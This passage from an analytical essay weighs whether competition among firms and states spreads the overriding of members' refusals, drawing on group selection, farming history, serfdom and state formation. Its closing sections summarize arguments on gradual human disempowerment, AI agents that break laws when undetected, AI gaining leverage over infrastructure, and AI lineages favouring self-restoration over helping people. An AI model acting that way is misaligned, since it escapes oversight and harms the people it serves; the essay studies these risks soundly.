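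McShea has three other reasons for doubt. First, selection needs a distinct entity to act on, and people belong to too many overlapping groups for most of them to be distinct. A family can span several villages, and a trade association can span several countries. Second, human specialisation is mostly behavioural, and people can reverse it. A dispatcher can retrain as a nurse, unlike a soldier termite, which can't become a worker. Third, the parts of a new individual usually become simpler. Mitochondria lost genes, and cells in complex animals have fewer internal parts than free-living single cells. McShea sees little sign of such simplification in people.

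Overlapping membership also affects override. A drivers' union with members at both Alder and Birch gives each driver support from outside the firm. If Birch also housed its drivers, schooled their children and ran the only clinic, it would be a more distinct entity in McShea's sense, and its drivers would have much less leverage.

McShea calls his judgements impressionistic and says that nobody has collected the data on interactions, growth and reproduction that would test them. He compares human societies with completed transitions in other species, so his argument does not rule out a transition that is unfinished or that takes a different path, as one based on Rainey's portable business systems would.

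Nejad Kourki gives the most weight to the lack of reproduction, and considers two attempts to get around it. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod treat bundles of traditions as the evolving individuals. Hunting large game, for example, combines separate traditions for making tools and processing meat. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are features of individuals and groups, much like traits in biology, and that a bundle of traits is not an individual. Claes Andersson and Tamás Czárán propose "socionts", early human communities integrated by a shared way of life. He objects that their proposal never settles on a scale. People moved too freely between small bands for a band to be a closed unit, and whole language groups didn't act together.

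Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) takes the opposite view, that human evolution was a full major transition. It treats the suppression of fitness differences within groups as the key ingredient. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a major transition, because a group can suppress rivalry among its members very thoroughly and still never reproduce.

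Even groups that have offspring may copy themselves badly. Yudkowsky raised this objection about corporate spin-offs, contrasting them with DNA, which makes roughly one copying error per hundred million letters in each generation. He argues that if a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations.

Suppose a firm differs from the average firm in its industry, and each spin-off keeps a fraction h of its parent's difference. After g generations, hᵍ of the original difference remains. After four generations, that is 6% if h is 0.5 and 96% if h is 0.99. Yudkowsky adds that even with perfect copying, corporations would have had at most about ten generations to evolve, while a gene with a 3% advantage needs hundreds of generations to spread through a large population.

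### Spread without reproduction

These objections count heavily against the idea of a firm as an organism, but much less against the spread of override, because a rule that staff may not refuse an instruction isn't a complex adaptation. Birch already has the rule, which can spread as Birch grows and others copy it.

Theorists of cultural group selection hold that norms and practices which make a group more cohesive can spread because the group outlasts or displaces others, or because others imitate it. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd argue that groups stay different long enough for this to happen because people tend to adopt whatever is common around them and punish those who break the norms. A newcomer therefore usually ends up behaving like the rest of the group, whereas a migrant in a simple genetic model permanently brings in different genes. On this account, competition can spread override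 between collectives that never become individuals.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that cultural group selection did much to shape human adaptations. Forager groups had few competitors and were replaced slowly, yet people adapted to new conditions fairly fast. People also learn from many others and from their own experience, so a practice often has no single source. These objections concern selection as the explanation of complex human skills. By contrast, a modern industry contains hundreds of firms that watch one another closely, and its managers can copy a written rule far more exactly than a forager can copy a hunting technique.

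Nejad Kourki allows for a weaker claim, that groups of people may have an interest in growing even if they have none in reproducing, and he considers this a promising subject for research. The spread premise requires only an interest in growing. But without reproductive selection, we have no reason to expect collectives to accumulate ever more refined mechanisms for controlling their members, as bodies did over hundreds of millions of years. If such mechanisms appear, people will have designed them, so people can also debate them beforehand.

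### The time replacement takes

How fast override could spread depends on how large an advantage it gives. Let p be the share of a trade's business done by firms that override their staff, and let s be the difference between their growth rate and that of the other firms, continuously compounded. Then the share changes at the rate

dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

This is logistic growth, slow at first, fastest when the two types of firm are equal and slow again near the end. The ratio of overriding to other business, p/(1 − p), grows exponentially at rate s. Going from a 10% share to a 90% share raises that ratio from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the time required is

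t = ln 81 / s = 2 ln 9 / s ≈ 4.39 / s

People can also undo override through strikes, lawsuits or a change of management. If a fraction u of overriding business reverts each year, the share settles at 1 − u/s when s is greater than u, and falls to zero otherwise. In the last column below, u is 3%.

| Growth advantage (s) | Years from 10% to 90%, no reversals | Eventual share with 3% reverting each year |
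|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 439 | 0% |
| 2% a year | 220 | 0% |
| 20% a year | 22 | 85% |
| 100% a year | 4.4 | 97% |

At 2% a year, replacement would take longer than most firms, laws and technologies last, and modest resistance would stop it. At 20%, it would take less than one career, and at 100%, it would finish before most legislatures could complete a consultation. We can therefore infer very little about whether override will spread from knowing only that it is somewhat advantageous.

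Imitation can make up for a weak growth advantage. If firms without override also adopt it at a rate proportional to how much business they see overriding firms doing, the imitation rate m adds to the growth advantage s. With a 2% growth advantage, an imitation rate of 20% cuts the replacement time from 220 years to 20. But managers can also imitate firms without override, and m becomes negative if they come to believe that staff refusals save money.

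Selection on Rainey's inherited devices would be slow by the same formula. Person–device pairs with a 10% advantage per human generation would take about 44 generations, or 1,100 years at 25 years each, to grow from a tenth of the population to nine-tenths. Firms and governments would redesign the devices many times before natural selection had much effect.

### Selection among firms

Economists have found that markets punish weak firms less harshly than one might expect. Chad Syverson (2011), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found ratios of more than five to one in those countries. Some of the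 gap comes from unmeasured differences in quality or price, but gaps this large shouldn't persist if competition quickly removed inefficient firms.

Around one American firm in twelve closes in a typical year, and about half of new firms are gone within five years. But most firms that close are small and young, and many fail for reasons unrelated to how they treat their staff, such as a bad location or an owner's divorce. A high closure rate speeds up selection for a trait only if closure depends on that trait.

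Useful practices spread slowly too. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free advice on routine matters such as tracking stock and recording defects. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, which suggests the plants had been missing a large gain. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom and others, 2020) reports that by 2017 the advised plants had dropped about half of the new practices. Many of the practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had demonstrably reached other firms in the study.

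Competition works faster in some trades. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so its makers compete only with others nearby. In an earlier study, Syverson found that places with many producers close together had higher average productivity and smaller productivity gaps between them, as one would expect if customers could easily leave the worst plants. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) attribute virtually all of the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s to more productive new shops displacing less productive ones. Shops opened by large national chains in place of single-shop firms played a disproportionate part.

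Retailing is probably the best precedent for Birch. A chain develops a way of running a shop and repeats it in hundreds of towns, while independent shopkeepers close. This is selection by growth, since the chain owns its branches and can shut them, much as new stems of an aspen clone belong to the same plant. Chains transformed retailing within a few decades without any company becoming an organism. None of these studies measured override, so they show how fast a more productive arrangement can spread, but not whether denying staff the power to refuse is more productive.

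### Selection among states and alliances

States once faced a considerable risk of elimination. About half of those on a map of 1816 no longer exist, as Tanisha Fazal observes in *State Death* (2007), and many were lost to conquest. Since 1945, states have rarely been eliminated by force. North Vietnam's defeat of South Vietnam in 1975 is one of the few exceptions. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition restored it within seven months. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany broke up or merged with a neighbour rather than being annexed after a lost war.

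Microstates show that states no longer need military strength to survive. Tuvalu and Nauru have roughly 10,000 people each and could not repel a serious army, yet both have seats at the United Nations. Their safety depends on other states continuing to respect borders, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that this restraint can fail. States can also lose territory, trade or influence without ceasing to exist.

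States also outgrow one another slowly. A state whose population grows one percentage point faster than another's would need about 440 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of their combined population. Economies can diverge faster, but a richer state does not automatically govern more people. Practices spread fastest among states through imitation. Governments can copy one another's tax systems, armies and surveillance tools within a few years, especially when they feel threatened.

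Luck may matter more than fitness in selection among alliances, because there are so few of them. In the Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, one unit at a time replaces a randomly chosen unit with a copy of itself, and fitter units are more likely to do so. Suppose one of ten alliances adopts an arrangement that makes it 10% fitter. The arrangement has about a 15% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 10% if it gave no advantage. If 100 of 1,000 firms start with the same advantage, takeover is almost certain. There are fewer than ten real alliances if we count only those with standing joint commands. NATO outlived the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991, but we can't tell from a single contest which of their many differences decided it.

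An alliance also depends on members that can leave. France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance, a choice with no obvious equivalent for an organ in a body.

### Copyable agents and workflows

AI could weaken the objection about copying more than it weakens any of the others. Much of what makes one haulier different from another is currently what its dispatchers and managers know, so it changes or disappears when those people change or leave. If Birch's AI agents assign the loads, train the recruits and settle the disputes, Birch can install the same agents in a new depot with the same instructions. In the earlier arithmetic, h might rise from nearer 0.5 to nearer 0.99. Bloom and colleagues found that managerial turnover was one of the most frequently cited reasons why practices lapsed in the Indian plants, and software doesn't leave for another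 job as a manager can.

Exact copying makes selection more effective but does not determine what selection favours. Alder can copy a rule that lets dispatchers refuse a route as exactly as Birch can copy a rule that forbids refusal. Copying may also reduce the differences between firms. If rivals can buy or reproduce Birch's workflow within months, its growth advantage will be short-lived, and the workflow will spread by imitation rather than through Birch's growth.

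Copying wouldn't turn branches into offspring either. Birch's owners have good reason to keep control of a new depot's money, software and contracts, and a depot that head office can close at will doesn't compete as an independent unit. Franchises are closer to being independent, because a franchisee bears its own losses, but the franchisor still writes the rules and decides who may open the next outlet. For Rainey's reproducing businesses to appear, someone would have to give up control of the copies, or the AI systems would have to found businesses of their own.

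Physical limits would also remain. Birch could copy its scheduling system to forty towns overnight, but it would still need forty yards, several hundred trucks and the licences to run them. Firms that sell bookkeeping or customer support need much less of this, so they could come closer to the growth rates at which replacement takes only a few years. States face the tightest limits, because a government that copies another's administrative software doesn't gain territory or citizens by doing so.

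## What did earlier competition between societies do to the people in them?

The spread of farming made human groups more powerful and may have made the people in them worse off. Gowdy and Krall (2015), in *The economic origins of ultrasociality*, attribute both effects to economic forces and competition between groups. They call a species ultrasocial if it has a complex division of labour, lives in something like city-states and depends almost entirely on farming. Humans qualify, as do a few insects such as leafcutter ants, which grow fungus for food.

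Farmers could increase what the land provided, while foragers could only gather it. In Gowdy and Krall's account, selection then favoured the groups that best managed land and water, divided up the work and exploited the advantages of size. *The Ultrasocial Origin of Our Existential Crisis*, the first chapter of Gowdy's later book *Ultrasocial*, describes a feedback loop in which farmers grow more than they need in case a harvest fails, the extra food supports more children, and those children need more fields.

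According to the chapter, the human population rose from a few million to over 200 million by 2,000 years ago. If it started at four million, it grew by about 0.05% a year over 8,000 years, too slowly for anyone to notice. A way of life with that growth advantage would take about 9,000 years to go from a tenth of the population to nine-tenths, by the replacement formula used earlier for freight firms.

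The chapter argues that this growth left individuals worse off. Foragers mostly lived as equals and did varied work, whereas farmers spent their days on narrow, repetitive tasks and were born into a class that largely determined their prospects. The chapter adds that human societies have suppressed individual autonomy far less completely than ant colonies have.

### Health after farming

Archaeologists can check part of this claim, because poor nutrition and disease leave marks on bones and teeth. J. Lawrence Angel (1984) compiled these averages from skeletons in the eastern Mediterranean:

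| Period | Height, men | Height, women | Median age at death of adults, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Palaeolithic, before 9000 BC | 177.1 cm | 166.5 cm | 35.4 / 30.0 |
| Mesolithic, 9000–7000 BC | 172.5 cm | 159.7 cm | 33.5 / 31.3 |
| Early Neolithic, 7000–5000 BC | 169.6 cm | 155.5 cm | 33.6 / 29.8 |
| Late Neolithic, 5000–3000 BC | 161.3 cm | 154.3 cm | 33.1 / 29.2 |

Men became almost 16 cm shorter and women 12 cm shorter. But more than half of the decline in women's height had happened by the Mesolithic, when most people in the region still foraged. Adults also died at about the same age throughout.

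Height also depends on ancestry, and farmers who migrated into Europe brought different genes. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the skeletal heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. After accounting for these predictions, the first farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than earlier foragers, though the gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted more fully for ancestry.

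Starchy crops were also bad for teeth. In a survey of many populations, Christy Turner (1979) found decay in 1.7% of foragers' teeth, 4.8% of the teeth of people who both foraged and farmed, and 8.6% of farmers' teeth.

The most dramatic figures come from Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people came to depend on maize about 800 years ago. Signs of anaemia became roughly four times as common and signs of infection three times as common, while estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19. The life expectancy figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if women have more children, a cemetery fills with more of the very young, and the average age at death falls even if nobody's chances of survival have changed. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that bone damage is ambiguous too. It takes time to form, so an infection scars the skeletons of people who survive for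 years but not of those who die within days.

Early farmers in many places probably ate worse than foragers, but it is much less certain that they died younger. Poor health also doesn't mean they were subordinated, since farmers who were short and had bad teeth may still have run their own farms.

### Households and incentives

In *Ultrasociality without group selection*, a reply to Gowdy and Krall, Krasnow argues that hardship would not show that groups had sacrificed their members. Natural selection favors reproduction, whatever the quality of life. A woman who raises four sickly children leaves more descendants than one who raises two healthy ones, so farming can spread through individual advantage alone. Krasnow also points out that foragers already had the mental abilities needed for complex societies, such as forming coalitions and spotting free-riders. Similar minds in similar surroundings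 could have built similar societies without selection between groups. He says Gowdy and Krall should have considered this alternative, but he does not test it.

Another reply in the same issue cites evidence from Çatalhöyük, a very large early settlement in what is now Turkey. Households there farmed small plots and stored their own produce, except for meat. This looks more like families responding to incentives than a collective forcing people to work for it. *Human agricultural economy is, and likely always was, largely based on kinship* (2016) likewise argues that families have probably always been the main productive units in farming. If so, a young farmer who had to obey someone was probably obeying a parent or grandparent, and competition between states can't explain this form of override because it existed before states did.

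Farming does not always lead to subordination, either. The anthropologist Hal Levine, also replying to Gowdy and Krall, notes that gardening peoples in parts of the Amazon and New Guinea have little social stratification. New Guinea's highlanders have farmed for around 7,000 years without founding a state. Levine thinks states also required war, the right environment and elites who wanted to expand their power.

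The comparison with ants is weakest on autonomy. The biologist Deborah Gordon has shown that harvester ants change tasks in response to the other ants they meet, and that no ant directs the work. A colony is therefore highly integrated without orders that a worker might refuse. Labourers on a royal canal had plans of their own, so the king needed overseers.

### Armies, grain and canals

Large historical datasets support a link between war and the growth of states. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin et al., 2022) used Seshat, a databank that describes past societies century by century, to test 17 possible causes of growth in the size of societies, their levels of hierarchy and the specialisation of their governments. The best of more than 100,000 combinations of these causes paired agricultural productivity with military technology, especially the iron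 weapons and cavalry of the first millennium BC.

This result fits the idea that competition favoured large, hierarchical states. But people in a hierarchy with many levels may still be able to refuse orders, and the study did not measure whether they could. The databank also has gaps. In 2021 some of the same researchers withdrew an earlier study, on religion, because of how they had treated missing records.

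Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) challenge Gowdy and Krall's emphasis on surplus more directly. In *The Origin of the State*, they found that growing cereals led to hierarchy, but found no similar effect of fertile land. They argue that this is because grain is easy to take. It ripens all at once, above ground, and keeps for months, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it away. Cassava can stay in the soil until the family wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest, so cassava farmers had more leverage than grain farmers.

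But the first governments may not have relied mainly on taking things. Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring (2023) studied southern Iraq, where rivers sometimes changed course and left farmland dry. Farmers who had irrigated their own fields then needed canals that no family could dig alone. States tended to form there, along with canals and tribute payments, even though the land had become less attractive to plunder. People there seem to have gained something from being governed, at least at first. But once their harvests depended on a canal, whoever controlled the water could make new demands.

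### Rivalry and the power to tax

War doesn't always strengthen central government. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2015) models rulers deciding whether to build a central tax system, which usually meant overriding local nobles and towns.

In an invented example, two states each collect 50 in taxes, and the winner of a war between them takes both revenues. One ruler can spend 6 on a reform that raises his revenue to 60. If success in war depends on money, the reform also raises his chance of winning from 50% to 70%. In a divided country, where nobles resist, the same reform costs 30.

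| Situation | Expected revenue without reform | With reform, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 50 | 54 |
| War decided by luck | 50 | 49 |
| War decided by money | 50 | 71 |
| War decided by money, divided country | 50 | 47 |

When luck decides wars, the threat of war discourages reform, because an enemy may capture the extra tax revenue. When money decides them, a united state gains a great deal from reform, but a divided one does better to forgo it and risk defeat. Gennaioli and Voth use data on 374 battles to argue that money replaced luck as the deciding factor in European wars after 1500, as guns, fortresses and standing armies made war more expensive.

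Poland-Lithuania shows what could happen to a divided state. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament and cancel everything passed in it. In 1717 parliament capped the army at 24,000 men, while Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 soldiers by 1740. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves.

Poland's neighbours thought the veto weakened the country. They bribed deputies to use it, Russia guaranteed it by treaty in 1768, and after the Poles abolished it in 1791, Russia invaded. But the veto belonged to nobles, who made up less than a tenth of the population, and most Poles were serfs with no say. Poland is good evidence that a state at war suffers if any one delegate can stop everything, but it is weaker evidence against a veto as narrow as that of Alder's dispatcher, who can stop one truck.

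### Technology and the structure of states

*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) gives the most general version of the argument. It holds that competition between states shapes how they are organised internally, and that technology determines whether the most competitive structure is good or bad for the people living in it.

On this view, a government with dangerous rivals has to keep up with whichever institutions produce the most power, so it can't choose them for its citizens' sake alone. Which institutions those are depends on technology. When a few horsemen in costly armour won battles, rulers had reason to give them land and authority over the peasants who worked it. Later, when victory depended on factories and millions of literate conscripts, governments had reason to educate those peasants' descendants, and sometimes to give them the vote. In both cases, the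 people's welfare was largely a by-product. If so, a different technology could reverse the gains ordinary people made in the industrial age, even if competition became no fiercer.

The argument depends on how closely technology determines a society's structure, and that link can be loose. In the Second World War, liberal democracies, a communist dictatorship and fascist states all fielded mass armies with tanks and aircraft, yet their people lived under very different governments. Competition also has to be intense enough that a government suffers if it chooses a weaker structure.

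Japan's isolation shows how long a country can go without pressure from rival societies. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes how the Tokugawa shoguns brought gunmaking under central control and preserved a society with the samurai at its top for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded that Japan open to trade, and within about 15 years the old order had collapsed. Dafoe says the Japanese had forgotten how to make firearms, but historians dispute this, since gunsmiths kept making matchlocks in limited numbers.

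The effects on ordinary Japanese were mixed. The new government conscripted peasants, who rioted against what they called the "blood tax". It also abolished most hereditary ranks, let people choose their occupations and founded a national school system. The old rules that bound a peasant's son to his father's trade were also a form of override, and foreign competition helped to end them.

Perry changed Japan without conquering it, because the Japanese anticipated the threat. Dafoe calls this kind of anticipation "vicarious selection" and compares it to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aircraft.

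In *Technological change and the international system*, Milner and Solstad (2021) found that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They argue that states compete more fiercely when power is spread more evenly, so leaders who fear attack or coercion do more to speed adoption. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, which is consistent with a causal effect. The finding concerns technology, and a government can build railways to keep up with its neighbours without copying how they treat their citizens.

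### Places to go

More rival states may mean more pressure on governments to modernise, but they also give people more places to flee. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, he forbade ordinary Protestants to leave. Perhaps 200,000 left anyway, and Brandenburg-Prussia attracted some of them with tax exemptions.

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that early states formed where people defeated in war could not leave. As farming villages grew, they fought over land. In the Amazon, the losers could move to another part of the forest and live much as before. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in about 78 narrow valleys enclosed by mountains, desert and sea. Losers there had no other land to farm, so they stayed and paid tribute. Villages grew into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into states, as the winners absorbed the losers.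 Carneiro called this confinement circumscription, and thought hostile neighbours could confine people as effectively as a desert.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. The economist David Schönholzer found that early states were more likely to arise on productive land surrounded by much poorer land, as Carneiro would predict. But at Caral, one of the oldest monumental centres on the Peruvian coast, dating from around 2600 BC, archaeologists have found no fortifications and little sign of war. Laser surveys published in 2024 revealed a network of settlements, roads and drained fields, begun around 500 BC, in the Upano Valley in the Ecuadorian Amazon. People evidently built on a large scale where they weren't hemmed in, although we don't know how much power anyone had over them.

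Rulers can create barriers to leaving, which Carneiro treats as given. Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. If peasants can farm empty land for themselves, a landlord has to pay them at least what they would earn there, which leaves him no profit from their labour unless the state stops them leaving. The ability to leave easily therefore gives members leverage, but it also gives the powerful a reason to restrict it.

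Both things happened in Europe when labour was scarce. After the Black Death, England's Parliament tried to hold down wages and restrict movement, but individual landlords defied these limits to attract workers, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In Russia, landlords also competed for peasants, but the state sided with those who wanted to keep them, and a law code of 1649 removed the time limit for recovering runaways. For drivers at Alder and Birch, the equivalent would be an agreement between the two firms not to hire each other's staff.

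Russia's later history suggests that override is neither always an advantage nor always a handicap. While most of its peasants were serfs, Russia took the largest share of Poland and defeated Napoleon in 1812. Then it lost the Crimean War of 1853–56 to Britain, France and their allies, whose steamships and rifles it could not match. Reformers wanted a smaller standing army backed by trained reserves, but they doubted that the state could safely train serfs to fight and then send them back to their masters. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, though historians disagree about how much the defeat influenced him. Serfdom had lasted through two centuries of military competition before it began to look like a weakness.

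## How does AI change what a collective needs from its human members?

Rulers and landlords in earlier centuries competed fiercely, but they all needed people to plough land, dig canals and carry rifles. That need gave peasants and soldiers some leverage even where they had no rights. If AI systems can do most of this work, collectives may lose much less by ignoring people.

Suppose Birch's dispatchers threaten to strike for the right to refuse dangerous routes, which would cost the firm $50,000 a year. A strike would cost Birch $400,000, or $300,000 if it covered the work with agency staff, so giving way is cheapest. Once software can cover the work for $30,000, turning the dispatchers down costs less than giving way. Birch may never install the software, and the dispatchers keep their jobs, but they lose the dispute because a strike can't cost Birch more than the cheapest substitute for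 their work.

Cheap monitoring also reduces workers' leverage, because a strike is hard to organise if managers hear about it first. If software reads the depot's messages and picks out the two organisers, Birch has to replace two people instead of forty.

### What members can withhold

Labour is members' most familiar source of leverage. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI may do both the narrow tasks and the complex ones, which would leave workers with fewer tasks to move to.

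Partial automation can increase the leverage of the workers who remain. Shipping containers replaced most of the men who once carried cargo by hand, but the remaining dockworkers could still stop a port. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of roughly 62% over six years. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Leverage may follow the same path, so we can infer little about a union's future strength from its strength today.

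Soldiers and police can refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces held back. A government with autonomous weapons would need fewer people willing to fire on a crowd, and with good enough surveillance it could detain the organisers before a crowd gathered. The technicians who maintain the weapons would have some of the power to refuse, but there would be far fewer of them.

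Taxes give citizens leverage because a government funded by taxes on wages loses money when people stop working or hide their income. If a few firms running AI systems paid most of the tax, the government would lose much less. Public payments to people who had lost their jobs could then weaken their position in one respect, because the government could stop the payments and they would have little tax to withhold in response.

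Members also have leverage when they know things the collective needs and can't easily learn without them. Cassava farmers had more leverage than grain farmers partly because a tax collector couldn't easily see or seize a crop that was still in the soil. Cheap sensors and software make more of what people do easy to observe and record. At Birch, each correction a dispatcher makes to the route planner can become training data, so doing her job well can slightly reduce her leverage.

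A member's departure hurts a collective only if the member is hard to replace. A driver's resignation matters less when another copy of the software can take over his work the same afternoon. Monitoring can also affect people after they leave. If the hauliers shared records of who had refused which instructions, a driver who quit might find that no other firm would hire him.

But a collective that needs people less also has less reason to stop them from leaving. Russian landlords bound their serfs to the land because they wanted their labour. East Germany built a wall partly because it was losing its doctors and engineers. A state that did not need its citizens' work might neglect them, but it would have less reason to keep them from emigrating.

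### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues turn the loss of leverage into an argument about whole societies. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
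3. AI that replaces human work and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. Firms that grow rich by replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

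The second step is the most important and the hardest to test. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is equal to about 70% of national income, so the economy has mostly consisted of people making things for other people. Nobody has observed a modern economy that didn't depend on people as workers and consumers, so nobody can measure how much of the economy's benefit to people came from this dependence and how much from law, habit or conscience.

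The argument relies on competition and doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist replacing people with AI to lose out to those who don't. They also apply this to countries. If some countries give up part of AI's economic benefit to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where citizens have the least influence.

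A collective's declining need for people mainly supports the last of the four premises in the argument for subordination, that nothing cancels the gain from override. Strikes, resignations and tax revolts all work against override, and they weaken as the collective needs people less. But a collective may gain nothing from overriding its members even when it easily could. If Birch's dispatchers seldom refuse a route and are usually right when they do, Birch may have no reason to take away their power to refuse.

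### Objections

The most direct objection is that people could use AI to defend themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the paper on the forum LessWrong that he doubts the scenario is plausible if developers can make individual AI systems do what their designers intend at little extra cost. With a capable and loyal adviser, people could see that they were losing influence and act to keep it. He worries more about a few people using AI to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning individual systems is not enough, because people may lose influence over society even if each system does its own job properly. For Birch's drivers, much depends on whose adviser is better, and a driver's AI may correctly tell her that she has no bargaining power without being able to give her any.

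People might also keep their influence as owners, living on dividends instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, goes further and argues that competition could work against owners themselves. He assumes that firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, the money left after they have paid everyone else. In simplified form:

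retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − replacement of worn-out equipment − taxes

If selection favours firms that retain more of their earnings, it favours lower dividends for the same reason that it favours lower wages. A firm with no owners would retain the most. Pueyo presents this as a thought experiment that assumes extremely advanced technology and markets hardly restrained by politics. The argument still has a gap, because retained earnings belong to the shareholders. Berkshire Hathaway went decades without paying a dividend, and its shareholders grew rich as the share price rose. Owners would lose out only if they also lost the power to sell their shares or replace the managers.

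The comparison with oil states is also open to challenge. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harm to democracy appeared after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect of AI revenue on citizens may depend on who controls it as well as its size.

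In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. People would then still be needed, though in different jobs. This objection is strongest where mistakes are expensive and someone must be held responsible for them. Elsewhere, its strength depends on whether human checks are worth their cost, which may change as AI improves.

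### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks reaches a more drastic conclusion by applying natural selection to the AI systems themselves. He argues that selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. Even if some developers build considerate systems, Hendrycks expects less considerate ones to outcompete them.

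He also expects selection to work quickly, because many generations of AI could pass in minutes. That seems too fast for selection by customers, since rapid copying speeds up selection only if the test is rapid too. Birch can copy a route planner in a minute, but may need months of deliveries to find out whether the new version is better.

In Hendrycks's account, leverage eventually passes from people to AI agents, because agents that run power grids or payment systems can withhold something people need, much as dockworkers can. Birch's owners would then be in a similar position to its drivers, which is why Hendrycks regards selfish AI as a danger to humanity and not just to employees.

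Selection can also favour AI that helps people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT work out when this happens. They model lineages, groups of AI instances that share infrastructure and inherited behaviour. An instance can put all its resources into making more copies or use some to help people.

Helping people slows an AI lineage's growth, and a healthier or richer humanity benefits rival lineages just as much. So selection does not favour helpful lineages, even if every lineage depends on people. It can favour them if a shared fault can disable a whole lineage at once and people then mostly restore the helpful instances. In that case, helping slows growth slightly in ordinary times but gives a large advantage after a failure.

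Suppose people give no rewards apart from restoration. The share of instances that selection leads to help people is then

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r, where r = 2s − 1

with f* set to zero if the result is negative and to one if it exceeds one. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up to help. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The last quantity, a, is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it.

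If the chance of failure is 2% and helping costs 10%, the formula gives these shares:

| Accuracy of targeting (s) | No self-restoration (a = 0) | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With these values, selection favours no helping at all if people's accuracy is below about 85.5%, even when the lineage can't restore itself. It also favours no helping once the lineage's own capacity reaches about 20% of people's, however accurate people are. But if the extra reward for helpful instances in ordinary times makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours helping all the time.

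Both conditions can erode. Human help is diluted as AI populations grow, and lineages may also put resources into restoring themselves. Selection switches abruptly from favoring help to favoring self-restoration once self-restoration gives more protection for the same resources. Targeting can decline too. Checking how AI systems behave takes effort, but everyone benefits if they behave better, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. Workers face the same problem in a strike, since those who keep working may still get the pay rise.

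Lo and Zhao also ask how many people would stay able to manage without AI. In their model, staying independent costs a person some offspring in ordinary times but protects against failures of AI. Selection favours an independent share of

p_H / c_H

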